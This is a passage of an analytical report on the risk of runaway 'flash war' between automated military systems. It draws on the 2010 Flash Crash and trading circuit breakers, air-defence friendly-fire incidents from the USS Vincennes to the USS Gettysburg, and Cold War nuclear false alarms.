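Another suspect, Navinder Sarao, was arrested in 2015. He traded partly from his home in west London and used spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders react to supply or demand that does not exist. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted running one of his spoofing programs about 14 times on the day of the crash. While it ran, its fake orders averaged more than 20 percent of all visible sell orders. The program moved these orders whenever the price changed, usually within half a second, so that nobody could accept them.

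Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but the spoofing charge concerned a day in March 2014, and he did not admit to causing the crash. He ran the same program more than 3,600 times over several years, including on the two days before the crash, without a comparable collapse. His orders may have weakened a fragile market, but they were not enough to cause the crash on their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* described his share of the blame as still "a subject of considerable debate".

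Whatever his share of the blame for the crash, Sarao fed other traders false information without breaking into anyone's computer, and relied on them and their programs to respond as usual. A state could do the same to a rival's automated weapons with decoys or fake radar signals. If two automated forces were close together, one false signal might set off both.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that halts an automated process when it moves too far or too fast. American exchanges had market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but in 2010 they had none for individual stocks. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes. A system called limit up-limit down later replaced this pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* described the system when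 it was still a proposal. Each stock can trade only within a band around its recent price, and trading in it halts if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The whole market also pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent.

The new rules faced their first serious test on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling at the opening. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reported more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares and hold a basket of other securities. In a sample of 462 funds, 90 had at least one halt and one had eleven, according to data in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

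The halts protected some investors from selling at absurd prices, but they also interfered with each other. A dealer who buys a falling fund normally limits the risk by selling something related, and cannot do so if trading in the related security has halted. Many dealers told the NYSE that they would have bought more that morning without such constraints, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). That review, written for the exchange, found that the number and speed of the halts made prices harder to see and slowed the recovery. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) noted that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows, so the halts often blocked the recovery they were supposed to allow.

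The NYSE had an interest in blaming the halts, because regulators were also looking at its own partly manual opening process. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. An SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains that the official index used the previous Friday's closing prices for any NYSE stock that had not yet opened there, so it showed a fall of at most 5.2 percent. A calculation from live prices gave about 8 percent, past the 7 percent trigger for the market-wide breaker, but the breaker followed the official index and did not trip. A military circuit breaker would also depend on accurate measurement, and the intensity of a fight is much harder to measure than a share price.

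Circuit breakers and trading pauses have had mixed results elsewhere. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016, and they suspended trading on their first day, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reported that CME used several ten-second pauses during a sharp fall in share futures in December 2018 and judged that they had prevented a harder one. CME was assessing its own safeguard, though, and no one can test what would have happened without the pauses.

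### What carries over to war

The Flash Crash is good evidence that systems which each follow a sensible rule can together produce a collapse that nobody chose. It is also a real, well-documented example of the kind of loop that the reaction model describes. The fund limited itself to a modest share of the trading, the fast traders avoided large holdings, and the dealers' systems stopped when prices looked wrong. The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, although its own sales had helped to create that volume. The rival forecasting systems that Marwala describes have a similar flaw.

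However, the traders sold to reduce their own risk, not to retaliate against each other, and the other side's intentions did not matter to them. When a dealer's system shuts down, the market also loses a buyer and the fall can deepen, whereas a weapon that stops firing usually removes a trigger for the other side. There is therefore no close military equivalent to the part of the crash in which dealers withdrew and shares sold for a cent.

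### Where war is more dangerous

The biggest difference from the crash is that nobody can halt both sides of a war. CME could stop E-Mini trading for everyone at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that combat has no such central control, and Paul Scharre made the same point in an article posted by CNAS (2018), writing that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". The Accenture case suggests that partial control may not be enough even in a market, because orders went where the slowdown did not apply. In a war, a government that pauses alone lets the other side attack without a response.

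Traders also want the market to survive, since they hope to make money in it the next day. When prices fall far enough, someone can profit by buying, and on May 6 buyers returned once they trusted their data. A battle has no equivalent of these buyers, and an enemy may see a pause as a chance to attack. Mounting damage does give both governments a reason to stop, but only after people have understood what is happening.

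The five-second pause that steadied the E-Mini seems to have worked by giving buy orders time to arrive. It was far too short for anyone to investigate the cause of the fall. People at the firms trading individual shares did investigate, and they needed many minutes. An officer trying to find out why two patrol boats are shooting at each other would also need minutes, so a military pause would have to last much longer than five seconds.

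Finally, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, and most of the other losses disappeared within half an hour. Trading losses are not always reversed. In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight about $460 million in 45 minutes, according to a reader's notes on Scharre's book *Army of None*. But money can be replaced, and a financial rescue or cancelled trades can limit the damage, whereas nothing comparable is possible after a missile has sunk a crewed ship.

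### Where war is less prone to runaway loops

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could erupt even more rapidly on a battlefield. This does not follow, because the speed and number of a market's transactions make a runaway loop easier to start, even though regulation makes trading easier to halt.

Physical military forces move slowly compared with electronic trading. In the 14 seconds in which the fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts, a patrol boat at 40 knots would travel less than 300 metres. The notes on *Army of None* similarly place exchanges of physical weapons closer to human timescales than electronic exchanges.

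Rival forces also meet far less often than trading programs do. Suppose one interaction in 100,000 goes badly wrong. A market with ten million trades a day would have 100 failures daily, while two navies whose machines met 20 times a day would have one in about fourteen years. However, militaries can learn very little from such rare failures. Regulators saw what went wrong in 2010, changed the rules, and then learned in 2015 how the new rules could fail. Two rival militaries could go years without an incident while a dangerous combination of rules remained in place.

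The analogy is closest for automated cyber operations. Cyber conflict already moves at machine speed, according to a summary of Rodriguez's interview with Scharre. Attack and defence programs could interact as often and as quickly as trading programs do, but without an exchange that can stop them all.

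## Accident records: air defences that fired on the wrong target

Some warships and missile batteries with automated air defences have shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Unlike the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, these mistakes led to weapons being fired. Military investigators later reconstructed what the machines detected and what the crews believed, in one case almost second by second.

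The mistakes had different sources. In a machine error, the system produces a wrong result, such as labelling an aircraft as a missile. In an interface error, the system has the right information but presents it in a way that misleads the crew. In automation bias, the crew trusts a wrong result from the system. People can also misread or misreport something without a machine causing the error. The source matters because giving people more control over a weapon helps if the software caused the mistake but can do harm if the crew did.

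### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many targets at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

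The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. It was 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship. Aegis recorded the flight on tape, and the recordings differ from the crew's beliefs on almost every important point:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Civilian throughout | Military, matching an Iranian F-14 fighter |
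| Height | Climbing, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its air corridor | Leaving the corridor to attack |

An interface error probably caused the misidentification. Aircraft carry transponders that answer an electronic query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport, but the area from which his device accepted replies did not move with the aircraft, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying signals unusually far that day, so he may well have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The military code appeared only briefly, but he announced a possible F-14 and others repeated the report.

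The altitude error was mostly human. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable. Navy medical staff suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The error was harder to catch because the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time.

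The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of automation bias, since the crew trusted each other over Aegis, which was right. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. There may have been some automation bias higher up, because the admiral commanding American forces in the Gulf agreed to the attack partly out of confidence in Aegis, but he had no live data link to check what the crew told him.

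About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds, while also dealing with the boats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the airline pilots were probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which was not in the gun battle, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

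Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report probably made no difference, because a silent aircraft from a military airfield was heading straight for a ship that was already fighting. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner.

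Crowe's first public account was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had described the aircraft as diving outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside it. After a clash between two armed forces, a rival government might have to decide how to respond with only a similarly false account.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

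During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they guarded. It judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

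Early on March 23, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traced the error to classification criteria based on many missiles from around the world. Criteria based only on the known threat from Iraq would have been harder for a landing jet to match. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's IFF query, probably because of a power fault that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second type of code, but nobody had loaded it.

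The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The crew's training, which taught the trust in software that Leys described, also stressed firing early and spent little time on false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Automation bias is clearer here than on the Vincennes, but calling it carelessness would be unfair, because the crew acted as the Army had trained them to and followed their rules of engagement. Waiting would also have put them in danger if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

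People made the decision to fire, although the Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously". The word here means that the battery was working largely apart from its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and concluded that the air defence crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed but also listed the software's criteria, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes as factors. Different sets of statistics can therefore classify the same accident as an equipment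 failure or an automation failure.

Less is public about the second shootdown, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's summary indicates that a Patriot system misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile, but the full report is classified, and the Board warned that the data were often not enough to establish exact causes.

The Board did identify some general weaknesses. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic". This suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles that the Patriots engaged.

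That ratio affects what share of a program's alarms are false. Suppose a program detects every enemy missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. During a heavy missile attack, almost all its alarms would be correct. The share of false alarms would be highest in a tense crisis before any fighting, when real attacks are rarest.

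The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision on whether to fire. That control would have been more useful with a better view of the airspace and more practice at recognising false alarms.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot battery

The closest recorded case to two defences reacting to each other happened on March 24, 2003, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, when a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to a Central Command statement reported by Fox News. Nobody was hurt.

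Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot had done the right thing, since he may have thought the radar belonged to an Iraqi missile system. Coyle also expected investigators to look at the Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar may lock on to a target without an operator. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an unofficial account, claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, the battery was operating without human control when the pilot decided to fire.

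The Tornado and F-16 incidents each show one half of a feedback loop. A Patriot crew fired on a jet because their system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and a day later a pilot fired an anti-radiation missile because a Patriot had locked on to him. If both incidents had involved the same battery and the same jet, each defence could have triggered the other. The pilot's response was also an escalation, because a radar lock does no damage by itself and he answered it with a missile.

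The exchange went no further. Forces on the same side have some ways to stop such a clash that enemies lack, including pilots' ability to call their own side for help. The airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, described other pilots who manoeuvred hard when a Patriot locked on to them and made frantic calls to American radar aircraft to have the lock broken.

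Something similar had already happened between real adversaries, although it was less automated. In November 1996, two American F-16 pilots patrolling southern Iraq fired anti-radiation missiles in separate incidents after their warning equipment indicated that Iraqi radar was tracking them. *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes* (Kozaryn, 1996) reports that Pentagon officials considered both responses appropriate under the rules of engagement. Because equipment already provided the warning and a standing rule already allowed a missile in response, automating the pilot's decision to fire would not require much new technology.

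### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after a night of fighting with the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) adds that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

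TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes weeks of repeated faults in the ship's IFF system and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. On the night of the shootdown, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had just started their shift. They also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

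The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The crew took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft, when the fault was in their own equipment. This form of automation bias is less obvious than accepting a wrong label. The Patriot crew in 2003 had also drawn a conclusion from a missing signal, and in both cases a broken identification system made a friendly aircraft look like an enemy.

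There was also plenty of human error. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly, and the investigators held the captain responsible. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak cohesion and sailors who did not challenge each other's mistakes. Its short summary does not mention the faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident.

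Stopping the attack also took a long time. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but Seck found that the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. This delay occurred even though everyone involved was on the same side and had access to common radio circuits. Two rival navies would also need to contact each other, agree on what had happened and believe each other.

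### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz

A friendly-fire incident during the 2026 war with Iran shows why early reports are weak evidence about automation. On March 2, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early reports pointed to a Patriot battery. By the next day, people familiar with the episode suspected a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, and ground-based fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. These accounts were anonymous and unofficial, but they are reason enough not to count the case as an automation failure.

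On December 4, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. The pilot ejected and survived. In a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. A US official also confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The full investigation is still under way, and Central Command has not said whether software contributed to the mistake.

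### Whether automation makes mistakes more common

Nobody has a reliable error rate for automated air defences. The Patriot campaign of 2003 comes closest to providing one, but the rate depends on what is counted. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Sorties are a rough measure of exposure, because many flights passed several batteries and others may have passed none. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, and mistakes were extremely rare as a share of those. They were much more common as a share of the targets fired at, which the Board's summary lists as nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were friendly.

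These figures do not show whether people would have done better without the software. No comparable force defended the same airspace manually, and a crew could not intercept a ballistic missile that way. Militaries rely most on automation when time is short and mistakes are likely anyway, so a simple comparison with slower, more manual defences would make automation look worse than it is. Near misses rarely enter the public record. Militaries also change their software and training after an accident, so an old error rate may not apply to the current system.

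Relying more on automation might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, but relying less on it might have saved the Tornado. If the suspicions about Kuwait are correct, a human pilot can also make a serious mistake several times in a row.

Automation probably changes how errors spread, even if it does not change how many occur. An officer's misreading of a screen usually affects one ship, but a poor classification rule or a software fault can affect every unit that uses the same program. The Navy found the Gettysburg's IFF problem on other ships too. In a crisis, several units could misjudge the same harmless event at once, and their agreement might look like confirmation.

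### An opponent that could not answer

In almost all of these cases, only one side fired. The airliner was unarmed, and most of the friendly crews tried to escape. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators in air defence, also examines the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, both also unarmed. The records are strong evidence that an air defence can fire on a harmless target, but they cannot show whether an adversary's automated system would respond, or how strongly. Incidents in which rivals shoot down each other's drones come closer to testing that.

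Better identification equipment could greatly reduce friendly fire without making a rival's patrol any easier to interpret. A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado, but a rival's aircraft would never send a friendly code. Defenders facing a rival have to judge its intentions from course, speed and behaviour, as the crew of the Vincennes tried to do.

Past attacks can also make the next mistake more likely. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf to emphasise that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons the captain of the Vincennes fired 14 months later. People changed the rules in that case, but a military that programmed the same lesson into its software would lower the threshold for firing on every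 ship that used it.

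## Nuclear warning and retaliation: false alarms and automatic launch

Nuclear warning systems have raised several false alarms of attack, and each time people decided not to fire. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the networks that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces. Their history is the longest record of two rivals watching each other with fast sensors while keeping weapons ready for use. The record is good evidence of how machines produce false warnings and how people catch them, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if machines could launch by themselves, because people always made the final decision.

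### The minutes available

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the order in which American sensors would detect an attack. Infrared satellites would detect the hot exhaust shortly after launch. Coastal radar would track submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars would find the land-based missiles several minutes later. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so each can check the other.

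The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, gives the warning times that American systems could provide:

| System | Target | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Northern radars, early 1960s | Land-based missiles | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars, late 1960s | Submarine missiles | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Infrared satellites, from the early 1970s | Land-based missiles | 25 to 30 minutes |

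A leader gets only part of this time to decide. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. As a hypothetical example, suppose detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 5, reaching and briefing the president 6, and sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos 10. These steps use 23 of the 30 minutes and leave 7 for the decision. If a submarine missile aimed at the capital arrives after 12 minutes, it lands before the briefing ends.

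### Launch on warning

The deadline matters mainly because some states keep the option to launch on warning. A president willing to wait for the first explosions has far more time, since submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later.

The United States risks limited military losses by waiting to launch. The columnist Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, counts 400 American missile silos. Each holds a missile with one warhead, and in 2019 the Arms Control Association, an American disarmament group, put the country's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,400. An attack that destroyed every silo would remove less than a third of those warheads, though it might also destroy bombers on the ground and submarines in port. Russia keeps more of its warheads on land and has more to lose by waiting.

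The American and Russian presidents can order retaliation before anyone has confirmed a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association, but neither has to. Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against it. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a similar posture, called "early warning counterstrike", as it builds warning satellites and fills new silos. Britain and France keep most of their warheads on submarines, so they have little reason to launch early.

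The late Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, thought that the option to launch under attack weakened older safeguards. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, war planners had previously relied on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. They relied on it less once they built their plans around launching under attack.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

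NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs missile warning, dealt with ambiguous signals almost every day. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 in which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Only four incidents reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. Nobody had ever convened a conference at the final level, which includes the president.

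The first of the four false alarms came on October 3, 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

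On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed an all-out Soviet attack. The picture was convincing because test software had generated it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that the attack did not look like a local fault because it appeared at four command centres. But all four displays had the same source, so their agreement could not confirm the attack.

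Robert Gates, later defence secretary, gave a second-hand account of how the alarm reached the White House. Odom told Brzezinski that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) puts the satellite check at six minutes after the alarm. By then fighters were taking off, and so was the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also raised their alert.

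NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. If Gates's account is also right, the alarm reached the White House before NORAD's doubts did. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre, but its commander admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The next year a 46-cent chip caused three more alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a timeline of the worst incident, on June 3, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received the first false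 numbers:

| Time after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, then 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | Officers end the threat assessment conference |
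| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Duty officers suspected an error from the start because their sensor displays showed no launches. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern and that different command posts saw different attacks. NORAD, which was responsible for assessing the threat, was the only one that could not see the false warning, because it had no screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts.

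Technicians installed a program to recognise the error if it happened again. It happened again on June 6, but the program failed to identify it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he relied on the people who checked it.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching nuclear weapons. Huessy, who defends land-based missiles against the charge that they are on a hair-trigger, cites their report against claims that the alarms nearly caused a war. In the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm because it had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. GAO was more concerned, telling Congress in 1985 that American forces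 had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The documents support the senators on the narrow point. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and nobody was preparing an order to attack. But none of these alarms happened during a direct military crisis between the superpowers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow.

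A false alarm could have coincided with real launches. On March 15, 1980, a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the early path of one initially seemed to put the United States within its reach. If the chip had failed that day, officers would have seen false numbers on one screen and real launches on another.

The March incident also shows a limit of automatic cross-checks. A launch rule that required both a satellite and a radar to detect missiles would have rejected the false alarms caused by the test data and the faulty chip. It might have accepted the training launch, because those missiles were real. People had to judge where the missiles were going and why the Soviet Union would fire only four.

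False alarms can also make a real attack harder to recognise. Brown worried that repeated errors might lead officers to ignore a genuine warning, and the senators asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported an American missile launch. The computer soon reported four more and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction.

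Petrov later explained that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Still, when he made his decision, he put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. He had to report before any missiles could have come into view of ground radar, which later confirmed his judgement by detecting nothing. The satellite had probably misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

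Stanislav Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation too, so popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war may overstate his role. Even so, if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the report would have reached leaders who were already nervous, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. His reasoning would also be difficult to build into a machine, because he considered what an attacker would be trying to achieve, while the computer only assessed whether the signal looked like a missile. That reasoning was fallible, since an enemy that wanted to destroy Moscow's command posts by surprise might well start with a few missiles.

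On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it resembled the start of an American submarine attack. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. According to the Arms Control Association, President Boris Yeltsin said the alarm had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. Operators kept tracking the rocket and within minutes saw that it was flying away from Russia.

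The radar worked correctly in this case. The failure to deliver Norway's letter was administrative, and better sensors would not have prevented it. However, a program that automatically compared each detection with a list of announced launches might have ended the alarm sooner.

### Alerts that feed each other

Most false alarms involve only one side. In 1983, Paul Bracken, an American expert on military command, described how both could become involved. Each superpower's sensors monitored the other's forces for signs of attack, so in a crisis the two warning systems behaved like a single system. If American bombers dispersed as a precaution, Soviet sensors would detect the movement and Soviet commanders might raise their own forces' readiness, which American sensors would then detect. Each step could be defensive and still look to the other side like preparation for a first strike.

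In the Cold War form of the feedback loop, the two sides raise their alert levels in response to each other instead of exchanging shots. Higher alert also changes how forces behave, because more weapons are ready to use and more people have instructions to act quickly. Sagan found an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and sounded the sabotage alarm. At a base in neighbouring Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead of the sabotage alarm. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

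A smaller version of the problem occurred on June 3, 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But under Pacific Command's procedures, such a conference was a reason to launch its airborne command post. The aircraft took off in response, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

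Journalists asked Pentagon officials that month whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and start a "chain reaction". One official, quoted by the National Security Archive, could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but he wrote after reading about it in the press. It is unclear whether Soviet sensors had detected anything.

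The historical evidence for a loop between the superpowers is therefore thin. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, and the Soviet leadership chose not to respond in kind. In the reaction model, the Soviet gain was close to zero. But this was because politicians deliberated for hours and decided that the alert was a bluff or a mistake. Bracken's argument is more convincing as an account of what the two systems could have done if commanders had followed standing procedures.

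### VRYAN and Able Archer

The closest approach to such a loop came in 1983, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack and the KGB was using VRYAN, a program that tracked the balance of power, to judge how likely one was. According to a 1990 review for the US president, the program combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a single score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe at 60. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

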